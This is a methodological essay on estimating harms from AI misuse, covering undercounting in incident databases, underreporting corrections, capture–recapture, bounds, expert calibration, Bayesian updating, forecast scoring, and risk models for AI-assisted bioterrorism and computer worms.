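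The AI Incident Database may record only a small share of AI-enabled attacks. A language model searching it for such attacks that caused breaches at large financial firms found one matching entry for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year. Verizon's dataset had 117 breaches at large financial firms in the first year and 50 in the second, whether or not they involved AI.

Incident databases miss some events, but they also contain duplicates and entries that aren't incidents. The OECD's monitor groups articles in four-day windows, so an article about the same event a week later can become a second incident. It also picks up articles about general trends. In a search for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and trend pieces, one case remained for 2024 and three for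 2025. Although this search was not about misuse, a search for deepfake fraud would have the same problem.

One entry in the AI Incident Database can represent thousands of victims. The database had 13 entries matching deepfake investment scams in 2024 and 21 in 2025. From these entries, a language model estimated that there were between 13 and 1,101 victims in 2024 and between 23 and 970,166 in 2025. The 62% rise in entries therefore gives almost no information about the number of victims.

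Mengesha and colleagues consider the databases a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm because so much harm goes unreported. For misuse, the databases are a safe lower bound only after someone has removed the duplicates and checked that each incident involved AI.

### Dividing by a reporting rate

The simplest correction for missing events is to divide the number of recorded events by the reporting rate, the share of real events that reach the dataset:

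estimated events = recorded events ÷ reporting rate

If one victim in ten complains, the FBI's 22,364 complaints imply about 224,000 victims. The reporting rate has to describe the same crime, period and dataset as the complaints.

Mengesha and colleagues apply this method to cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI links to AI-generated media. They cite research for the US Federal Trade Commission in which about 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. They therefore multiply the FBI's complaint count by about 20 to estimate 1.24 million victims in 2025. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many of the complaints involved deepfakes.

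The one-in-20 reporting rate is a poor match for cryptocurrency investment fraud. It comes from surveys of mass-market consumer fraud conducted between 2005 and 2017, whereas complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud averaged about $117,000 each. If 1.24 million people had lost that much, the total would be about $146 billion, nearly three-quarters of what Lukosiute and colleagues estimate individuals lose to all cybercrime worldwide. Either the unreported victims lost far less than the reported ones, or people who lose $117,000 complain much more often than one time in 20, and probably both.

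Underreporting distorts the estimated share of crimes that involve AI only if victims report AI-assisted crimes at a different rate from other crimes. If one victim in ten complains in both groups, the share stays at 2.2%. Suppose the rate for other crimes remains one in ten, but only one in 20 victims of AI-assisted crime complains, perhaps because skilful fakes leave more of them unaware of the fraud. The corrected share is then 4.3%. If one in five complains instead, perhaps because deepfakes frighten people, it is 1.1%. These calculations assume that crimes are correctly labelled as involving AI or not, so an analyst who doubts the labels should correct them first.

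### Capture–recapture

When the reporting rate is unknown, researchers can sometimes infer it from two incomplete lists. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch later and count how many have marks. Epidemiologists use the same idea to estimate how many cases of a disease their registers have missed.

Suppose banks have a list of 200 deepfake frauds from one year, the police have a list of 150, and 30 frauds appear on both. A fifth of the police cases are on the banks' list. If the police cases are typical, the banks' list contains a fifth of all deepfake frauds, so there were about 1,000. In general, for lists of sizes n₁ and n₂ with m events in common:

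estimated events = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

The two lists together contain 320 different frauds, so about 680 are on neither. The 95% interval for the total, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 700 to 1,260 frauds. If only three frauds had appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 10,000 and almost worthless, because one more match would lower it to 7,500.

The method assumes that both lists cover the same kind of event in the same period, that analysts can tell when two entries describe one event, and that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. If analysts recognised only 20 of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. If victims who had told their bank saw no need to call the police, the overlap might fall to 15 and the estimate would double to 2,000.

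For AI incident databases, the error probably goes the other way, making the estimate too low. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on many of the same sources. Suppose newspapers cover 500 of 10,000 incidents, and each database independently includes 60% of those 500. Each database then has 300 incidents, and 180 are in both. The formula gives 300 × 300 ÷ 180 = 500, which is the number of incidents that newspapers covered. The true total is 20 times larger.

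Large crimes cause a similar bias. A fraud that costs $5 million is likely to reach the bank, the police and the press, but one that costs $500 may reach none of them. The overlap then consists mostly of large frauds and makes both lists look more complete than they are. Analysts can reduce this bias by estimating separately for each range of losses. A third list also helps, since it lets them measure how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other, but they must still assume something about the events missing from all three.

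The best lists to compare are those whose compilers find events in different ways. An AI provider finds them through the attacker's user account and an insurer through the victim's claim, so neither depends on news coverage. Analysts could match the two lists where the provider's logs include the names of the targeted companies. The matches would still cover only crimes in which the attacker used that provider and the victim had insurance.

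### Bounds

An analyst who isn't willing to assume that unreported crimes resemble reported ones can still calculate the lowest and highest values that the data allow. Suppose victims report 10% of crimes, and 2.2% of the reported crimes involve AI. The unreported 90% could involve AI never, always or anything in between:

lowest share = 0.10 × 2.2% + 0.90 × 0% ≈ 0.2%

highest share = 0.10 × 2.2% + 0.90 × 100% ≈ 90%

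The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for data with missing cases. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists it among the methods that researchers could apply to AI incident databases, though the paper is about automation failures, not misuse.

A range from 0.2% to 90% is too wide for setting an insurance premium, but it shows that the data alone are consistent with almost any answer, and that anyone who offers a precise figure has added an assumption. Even this range depends on the labels on reported crimes being correct. If they could all be wrong, the range widens to 0% to 100%.

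The analyst can then add assumptions one at a time and see how much each narrows the range. If the analyst is confident that AI is between half and five times as common in unreported crimes as in reported ones, then AI is involved in between 1.1% and 11% of unreported crimes, and between 1.2% and about 10% of all crimes. Readers can replace these assumptions with their own, which a single corrected figure would not let them do. For example, a reader who thinks five times is too low can use ten, which raises the upper limit for all crimes to about 20%.

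Bounds are most useful when a decision depends on whether harm exceeds a threshold, because even a wide range may lie entirely on one side. In 2025, victims reported $3.05 billion in business email compromise losses to the FBI. The losses AI added cannot exceed total losses, reported and unreported, even if criminals used AI in every case and would have failed without it. That total would reach $100 billion only if the complaints captured about 3% of it. An analyst who thinks they capture at least 10% can conclude that AI added less than $31 billion through this crime that year, without knowing how criminals used AI. This conclusion applies only to the kinds of loss and the victims that the complaints represent, and the limit could be higher in later years.

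### False trends

Comparisons between years are reliable only if the errors stay constant, and with AI incidents several are likely to change at once. If journalists become more interested in AI and the share of incidents that reach a database goes from 2% to 3%, the count rises by 50% with no additional harm. If their interest fades, the count falls with no reduction in harm. A new law that requires companies to report incidents can also raise the count suddenly.

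The databases also depend on a few people. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. If several of the most active contributors took new jobs and stopped submitting, the number of recorded incidents could fall sharply.

The FBI did not capture the label in 2023 or 2024, so the first comparison will be possible when it publishes figures for 2026. By then victims will have heard far more about AI, and some who would not have mentioned it in 2025 will do so. Suppose labelled complaints rise by 50%, and an analyst thinks victims' readiness to mention AI could have changed by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction. The real change could then be anything from no increase to a rise of 125%.

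One check that can help separate a real trend from a false one is to compare the AI category with similar crimes that the same change in reporting would affect. Total complaints of investment fraud rose by about half, from 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. If complaints that mention AI and those that don't both rise by half in some later year, the rise is little evidence of growing AI misuse. If only the complaints that mention AI increase, either criminals are using AI more or victims are mentioning it more, and the comparison can't show which.

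To distinguish those two explanations, the FBI could have analysts reread a random sample of complaints from each year, without knowing the year, and judge AI involvement from the details of the crime. If a victim describes a video call with a person whose face flickered, that is evidence of a deepfake whether or not the victim used the term. The FBI still has its older complaints, so it could include 2023 and 2024 and would not have to wait years for a trend.

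Another check is to count the most serious cases separately. Thefts of more than $10 million have probably always reached the police or the press, so a change in reporting should affect them least. If the number of small cases doubles while the number of large ones stays flat, wider reporting is a likely explanation. But AI might mainly help with small frauds, or the number of large cases might have stayed flat by chance because there are so few.

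Analysts should count incidents by the date of the crime, not the date of the article, because news stories can appear months or years later. For a news-based database, they can recount using only the outlets and contributors that were active throughout the period. To test the effect of a reporting law, they can compare places with and without it and look for a jump in reported incidents in the month it took effect. Criminals have no reason to change their behaviour on that date, so a sudden jump only where the law applies is probably due to the law.

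If the trend holds after these checks, the number of incidents has probably risen, but AI use may have risen faster. Mengesha and colleagues give an example from self-driving cars, whose makers must report certain crashes to the US road safety regulator. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. By their estimate, the distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. They tried the same calculation for AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfake investment scams but gave up on both because nobody records failed attempts.

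## Combining incident data with expert judgment

Even well-corrected records leave gaps that experts have to fill, such as how many attacks failed or what a new model will change. But an analyst can use the records to decide which experts to trust, revise the experts' estimates, and later check whether those estimates were right.

### Testing experts on questions with known answers

The best-known way of doing the first is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Experts first answer calibration questions from their own field, to which only the analyst knows the answers, and then estimate the unknown quantities.

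For AI misuse, the questions can come from incident data. An analyst could ask how many complaints the FBI labelled as AI-related in 2025, or how many of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days. The analyst should ask for the published figure, because nobody knows the true number of crimes. Figures that will be published a few weeks after the exercise work best, since no expert can have read them.

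For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many questions, the true answers should fall into a good expert's bins in roughly those proportions.

The calibration score measures how far they depart from them. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for N questions:

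T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s ÷ p)

Here s is the share of true answers that fell into a bin, and p is the share that should have fallen there. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, so a higher score is better.

Suppose experts A and B each answer ten questions. A's four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, which gives a T of 0.89 and a score of 0.83. B's bins contain 2, 3, 2 and 3. Half of the true answers lie outside the ranges B was 90% sure of, so T is 10.6 and the score is 0.014.

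An expert could avoid B's mistake by giving very wide ranges, so the model adds an information score that is higher for narrower ranges. The score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one that covers every value anyone on the panel gave, the true answer and a small margin on each side. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off gets no weight. If B's information score were twice A's, A would still get 97% of the weight.

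The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' whole distributions. Averaging only the ends of their ranges is a common mistake. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. The SaferAI simulation avoided this by drawing from one expert at a time, which amounts to averaging the distributions with equal weights.

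### Whether weighting improves accuracy

The main evidence comes from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020). It covers 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions on subjects from ice sheets to food poisoning. About three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level.

The performance-weighted method's errors were 39% smaller than those from averaging the experts' middle values. The paper reports a 65% reduction, but 65% is how much larger the averaging errors were. Most of the improvement came from combining the experts' whole distributions, which cut the error by 32% even with equal weights. Performance weighting removed about 12% of what was left. The easiest improvement is therefore to ask every expert for a range and combine the resulting distributions instead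 of averaging the middle values.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes early tests of Cooke's method for using the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. Cooke and colleagues also ran a fairer test, using 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score the panel. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 42 of the 49 studies. However, the test still used the method's own score, which multiplies calibration by information, and the advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. Calibration was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting, although a perfect forecaster would average only 0.5.

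They also checked whether good scores were luck by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times and comparing the real panel with the shuffled ones. If the experts differed only by chance, the real panel's average calibration would land in the top 5% in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, so some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

It is hard to identify good experts with a short test. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a criticism that ten questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Related questions make the problem worse. In one study that Calleo reanalysed, 15 experts answered 21 questions about political violence, eight of which asked how many terrorist attacks occurred in different regions in 2016.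 An unexpected worldwide surge in attacks would have made an expert's answers to all eight too low. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 unrelated ones.

All 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001, and the model gave 98% of the weight to one of them. Correcting for the related questions reduced that expert's weight to 85%, but the panel still did badly. The two experts with the highest information scores had the two worst calibration scores.

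A misuse panel could easily have the same problem if all its questions came from one FBI report, because a single change in how people report crime would affect every answer. The questions should come from several kinds of record. Even then, a test of ten or twenty questions is better at identifying experts whose ranges are far too narrow than at ranking the rest, so an analyst should publish the equal-weighted result next to the weighted one.

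### Updating an estimate with counts

Suppose a panel expects two serious AI-assisted attacks a year on a country's hospitals, but is very unsure. The analyst can express this as a gamma distribution, which describes quantities that can't be negative. It has two parameters, shape and rate, and its mean is the shape divided by the rate. A shape of 1 and a rate of 0.5 give a mean of 2 and a 90% range from 0.1 to 6 attacks a year.

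The settings have a convenient meaning. The shape works like a number of attacks already seen and the rate like the number of years spent watching, so the panel's opinion counts for as much as one attack in half a year of records. To update it, the analyst adds the new attacks to the shape and the new years to the rate. If hospitals record three attacks in two years, and every attack gets recorded:

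shape = 1 + 3 = 4

rate = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5

updated mean = 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 attacks a year

The result lies between the panel's estimate of 2 and the recorded figure of 1.5. It is closer to the recorded figure because the records cover two years, and the panel's estimate is given only as much weight as half a year of records.

Now suppose that only a quarter of attacks get recorded. Two years of such records contain as many attacks, on average, as half a year of complete ones. The analyst therefore adds 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 to the rate:

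updated mean = (1 + 3) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 attacks a year

The same opinion and the same three attacks now give an answer two and a half times as high.

| Share of attacks recorded | Records alone | Updated mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 a year | 1.6 a year | 0.5 to 3.1 |
| 50% | 3 a year | 2.7 a year | 0.9 to 5.2 |
| 25% | 6 a year | 4 a year | 1.4 to 7.8 |
| 10% | 15 a year | 5.7 a year | 2.0 to 11.1 |

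The panel's opinion affects the estimate much less than the reporting rate does. If the panel had expected four attacks a year instead of two, with the same shape parameter of 1, the estimate under full reporting would have risen only from 1.6 to 1.8.

Collecting more data doesn't solve this. With 30 recorded attacks in 20 years, the updated mean would be 1.5 attacks a year if every attack was recorded and 5.6 if only a quarter were. Each estimate would have a narrower range, but the two would be further apart than before. The share of attacks recorded can't be worked out from the count, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as a victim survey or a comparison of two lists. If both reporting rates are still plausible after that, publishing both results is more informative than publishing an average.

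In the table's last row, the estimate from the records alone is 15 attacks a year, while the panel expected 2. The updated mean of 5.7 is a compromise that neither source supports. An analyst who sees such a gap should first check whether the panel or the assumed reporting rate is wrong.

The method also assumes that attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, so one gang that hits 30 hospitals in a weekend should count as one campaign. If better AI models have made attacks more common, older years should count for less, for example by halving both the number of attacks and the number of years from before a major release. The starting estimate can also come from a source other than a panel. Srivastava and Sah, writing about automation failures, suggest starting from an industry's own base rate and refining it as incidents accumulate.

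### Combining sources that disagree

Most estimates draw on several sources. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and concludes that nobody yet has a principled way to combine incident records, test results and expert judgment. It also notes that sources can differ widely on how much damage was done. Some precautions are still clearly worthwhile.

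The analyst should trace each figure back to its raw records. The two mid-November counts of software flaws that Cornelißen reported, from VulnCheck and CVE.ICU, cover the same public list, so it would be wrong to add them together or, less obviously, to treat them as independent confirmations. The same applies to any survey, vendor estimate or expert opinion that is based on the FBI's totals.

The same incident can appear on two lists, such as an insurer's and the police's, and should count only once. Matching the entries requires dates, amounts and victims' names, which published totals leave out.

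A subtler kind of double counting happens when experts already know about the events in the data. If the hospital panel had read about the three attacks before it estimated two a year, updating the estimate on those attacks would count them twice. The simplest remedy is to update only on events that became known after the experts answered.

Sometimes independent sources still conflict. Suppose one survey puts losses at $15 billion to $25 billion and another at $40 billion to $60 billion. A standard formula that weights each by its stated precision would give a narrow range somewhere in the gap between them, which neither survey supports. The surveys probably define losses differently, or one has an error that its stated margin doesn't include. Until the analyst finds out which, the combined range should run from $15 billion to $60 billion.

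Once each input has a range, a simulation can show how uncertain the result is. Suppose victims report $1 billion in losses from a type of fraud. An analyst estimates that reports capture about 20% of the money lost, that AI plays a part in 20% of losses, and that 20% of those losses would not have happened without AI. The central estimate of the harm AI added is then $200 million. Each 20% could be anything from 10% to 40%, so the analyst simulates the range of possible results, as the SaferAI team did.

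If the three errors are unrelated, 90% of the results fall between about $60 million and $660 million. If they all push the harm estimate in the same direction, the range is $25 million to $1.6 billion, and the average rises from about $260 million to $440 million. Errors are often correlated. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection, as Jackson and colleagues point out, yet most risk models treat such quantities as independent. A risk model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be correlated, far too many to estimate from sparse data. Running the simulation once with no correlations and once with strong ones at least shows how much the independence assumption affects the results.

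### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Experts seldom learn whether they were right about AI misuse, partly because few of them write down forecasts that anyone could check. A usable forecast includes a probability or a range, a deadline, and the source that will be used to check the outcome.

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower is better. One resolved example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which asked about critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. The 67 forecasters' final combined probability was 4%, and the question resolved as "No":

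Brier score = (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016

A forecaster who had said 30% would have scored 0.09. Had such an attack happened, the 4% forecast would have scored 0.92.

The good score is weak evidence by itself. If the true chance had been 20%, the answer would still have been "No" four times out of five. The 4% was also the last forecast before the question closed, when little time remained for an attack. A "Yes" required public reports that a state was behind the attack and that AI had played a substantial part. A disruptive attack in which nobody noticed the AI's role would have counted as a "No", so even forecast scores depend on the reporting rate.

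Forecast ranges should be scored too, using the forecast's original wording and numbers. In February 2026, FIRST forecast a median of 59,427 new CVE records for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). SecurityBrief (2026) reported that the count through April was 46.3%, or 6,420 records, above projection. Those figures imply a projection of about 13,900 for the four months, but an even share of FIRST's published median would be about 19,500. The count was only about 4% above that share.

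The larger miss came from a later forecast. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) extended the trend through April and projected 65,632 CVEs for the year. VulnCheck's November count was already 53% higher than that projection. The count was still within February's wide interval, but the final total will exceed that interval if the autumn's pace continues. Forecasters can't predict a sudden change in how people find flaws by fitting a trend line to past records.

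### A forecasting study on AI and biology

The most informative recent test of experts on AI-enabled harm concerns biology. In mid-2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each trial group would complete all three core tasks.

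| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups expected AI to help, but it made no detectable difference. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

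The result is stronger evidence that the forecasts were too high than that AI does not help. The percentages correspond to five successes among 76 people and four among 77. These counts are far too low to fit the 27% forecast, but they are compatible with AI having nearly tripled the success rate. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and today's models are far more capable.

Parry and colleagues then asked how the result changed the forecasters' estimates of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which AI made success five times as likely, the median rose to 0.7%. So they treated the trial as evidence about outbreaks, but gave it only modest weight.

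Nobody will be able to score the outbreak forecasts in the same way. In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a similar epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. Ten years without an epidemic would have a 97% chance at the lower rate and an 86% chance at the higher one, so that outcome would barely help distinguish between them. Trials like Active Site's are therefore very useful, because they settle an intermediate question within months.

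The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* offers evidence against replacing specialists with superforecasters, and against the view that specialists exaggerate AI's abilities. It scored 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI, but superforecasters did so by more.

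Individuals in that tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues", although the group's median did much better than its typical member. Accuracy on short-run questions had no clear relation to people's views on long-run risks. This seriously limits performance weighting. Questions about past fraud losses can identify experts who know how uncertain they are about fraud, but there is little reason to assume the same people will be the best judges of an engineered pandemic.

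A similar test will soon be possible for cyber harm. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, GovAI asked a small group of experts for the probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI able to power such worms was widely available. The year's outcome can test the higher figure only if such AI did become widely available. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. These forecasts will take much longer to check, and until some of those years have passed, they only record the experts' opinions.

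### Do numbers give false precision?

Many people distrust estimates that combine incident data with expert judgment. They argue that if nobody knows the reporting rate, "1.6 attacks a year" is a guess that looks like a measurement, and a vague phrase would be more honest. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe similarly worried that detailed models built on poor data could create a false sense of accuracy.

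Publishing a number is risky because people repeat it without its caveats. Many readers of the claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware never saw how the attacks were counted. But a vague phrase hides the guess without removing it. One person may take "a significant risk" to mean 2% and another 40%, so they can agree on the phrase while disagreeing about the size of the risk. Murray and colleagues make a similar point in defence of publishing their uncertain figures, arguing that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. A developer that releases a model has judged the risk to be low enough, whether or not it wrote down a figure.

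False precision comes from reporting too many digits or too narrow a range. The SaferAI simulation's estimate for small-company ransomware is $103 million, but the ends of its 90% range differ by a factor of 200, so the last two digits are meaningless. An analyst can avoid both errors by writing "around $100 million, but possibly ten times more or less," which is as precise as the model supports.

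An analyst can reasonably give a single figure with a margin of error when events are numerous, exposure is known and the reporting rate is fairly stable, as with an insurer's claim frequency. If the answer depends mainly on something that can't be learned from the data, such as the share of attacks that go unrecorded, the analyst should give at most a range and state the assumption behind each end. When several such unknowns multiply together, or respectable sources differ by a factor of ten, the analyst should give only an order of magnitude. This applies to global cybercrime losses and to almost any current estimate of the total harm that AI adds.

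An order-of-magnitude estimate is often enough, since even a wide range can lie entirely on one side of a threshold. If the threshold is $1 billion and the range is $300 million to $3 billion, more decimal places would not help, and a developer has to find better data or decide how much risk of crossing the threshold it will accept. Rough models can also support the same decision even when their totals differ. Jackson and colleagues give the example of two models with very different damage estimates that rank the same safeguards in the same order. A company could use that ranking to choose which safeguard to build first without knowing which total was right.

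## Estimating harms that past incidents do not show

Counting past incidents fails for harms that have no precedent, such as a deliberately started epidemic. It can also fail for common harms, such as break-ins, because a new AI model can change how often they happen before anyone publishes figures that show the change.

### What a clean record rules out

An event that has never happened can still have a rate above zero. Suppose events arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, so that the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). An analyst can ask how high λ could be before a clean record became surprising, in the sense that it would occur less than 5% of the time:

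e^(−λT) = 0.05

λT = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3 ÷ T

Under the statistical rule of three, if no events occur in n years, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ n events a year, at 95% confidence. Three years with no events are therefore compatible with any rate from zero to about one event a year.

That limit may be good enough for a minor harm, but it is nearly useless for a catastrophe. If one event would do $100 billion in damage, three years without an event are compatible with expected harm anywhere from zero to $100 billion a year. Showing that the rate is below 1% a year would take 300 years without an event.

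Watching more places at once doesn't help much either. If 10,000 hospitals go three years without a certain kind of attack, the record covers 30,000 hospital-years and the upper limit is one attack per 10,000 hospital-years. Across all 10,000 hospitals, that is still up to one attack a year.

In practice, the limit is often higher than the formula's result. If investigators would recognise only a quarter of such attacks, the limit is four times as high. If the concern is a model released six months ago, only those six months count, so the limit is six events a year.

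### GovAI's estimate for a deliberate epidemic

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), who works at GovAI, estimated the risk that a lone attacker or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. Nobody has ever caused such an epidemic, so he split the risk into six quantities and gathered what evidence he could find on each. Where the table gives three values, they are for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else.

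| Quantity | Baseline | With the AI he describes | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same | Education and wealth statistics |
| Share who could succeed in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% | Expert surveys and interviews |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 67%; 26%; 26% | Same | Past plots and other crimes |
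| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 | A few past cases and judgment |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | Same | Private conversations with experts |
| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | Same | Natural epidemics |

The top and bottom rows have the best support, because governments count graduates and historians have centuries of records on epidemics. For the practical obstacles, Righetti relied on reference classes, which are groups of comparable events with a known frequency. Terrorists succeeded in 263 of 581 recorded attempts (45%) to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 (21%). He also found that 2 of 32 plots against American presidents injured or killed the target, and that 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. These rates range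 from 6% to 78%, so the estimate depends mostly on which events the analyst considers comparable.

The number of people who would try is even harder to estimate. One database of past cases contained about two science graduates in 30 years who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could. Even if both are good matches, a count of two is compatible with a long-run average of 0.24 to 7.2 cases per 30 years. Public records also miss plots. They contain about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told Righetti that the true rate was above ten a year. His 90% range for science graduates is 0.003 to 0.3 attempts per million, a factor of 100.

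Righetti's AI scenario supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete a demanding virology task in a randomised trial, and that a panel of security specialists rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. He estimates that the number of capable people would then rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per life, the extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion a year.

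A trial could confirm only part of that increase. Multiplying the central values in the table gives a probability of 0.16% without the AI and 1.14% with it, close to Righetti's simulated results. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate changes, from 1% to 11%, the probability rises to 0.47%, about a third of the full increase. The rest comes from his assumptions that AI would also help biologists and untrained people, and that more people would try once success looked more likely. Those are reasonable guesses, but neither test would measure them.

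The death figures are also medians from a simulation, so they understate the average. The published ranges look roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). For a lognormal distribution this wide, the average is about four times the median, so the expected added harm would be nearer $400 billion than $100 billion.

The report is also inconsistent about the share of graduates who would overcome practical obstacles. The figure is 50% in the text, 26% in one table, and 33% in the summary, where it is wrongly labeled as the share who would be caught or stopped. Using 50% instead of 26% would nearly double the estimated number of capable graduates.

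Righetti considers the evidence weakest on attackers' intent and on whether known viruses could cause an epidemic. The specialists he surveyed split into two groups on the second question, and his 20% figure rests on private conversations that outsiders can't check. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were similar, with the yearly probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. But they had read his reasoning first, so their estimates don't independently confirm his.

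Trials can at least improve the laboratory figures. Active Site ran a trial with 153 novices that was fairly close to the one Righetti describes, and detected no difference from AI. The 95% interval for AI's effect runs from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 6, so the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of Righetti's 10-point threshold, at least on those tasks, though today's models may reach it. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts worry that variable biological data and unwritten laboratory skills make it hard to set a baseline or to track AI's effect over time.

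### GovAI's estimate for computer worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, and its main evidence is two attacks from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya. Having two cases is much more useful than having none, but they still leave a lot uncertain.

Even the costs of WannaCry and NotPetya are uncertain. The report puts WannaCry at about $1 billion, a tenth of the high-end estimate that Lukosiute and colleagues cite, and NotPetya at about $10 billion. The NotPetya figure relies on a study of eight companies outside Ukraine. These companies lost $1.8 billion, and businesses further down their supply chains lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. A rougher calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's estimate of the damage to Ukraine, gives a worldwide total of only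 $2.6 billion.

WannaCry and NotPetya could both have been much worse. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's creators tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. The report estimates that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion. An analyst who averaged the two recorded losses would get $5.5 billion and miss this possibility.

The attacks are also a natural experiment. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. North Korea and Russia each used them in a worm within about two months. The report concludes that the main obstacle to such worms is building tools of this quality, which it calls "elite exploits", and that many more people would release worms if AI removed that obstacle. Individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998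 and 2005, when security was weaker.

The same experiment provides some evidence against that conclusion. Anyone could have used the leaked tools, yet no amateur or criminal gang released a major worm with them. The report's explanation is that patches removed the opportunity within about three months, so amateurs may have run out of time. The earlier worms are also an imperfect comparison, because only two of the 15 major ones between 1999 and 2008 damaged data.

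The report estimates the risk by sorting attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the leading cyber powers. For each class, it multiplies the probability that an attacker can launch a worm by the probability that at least one is willing. It then calculates the chance of an attack from any class and multiplies that by the damage. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build elite exploits within three months, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

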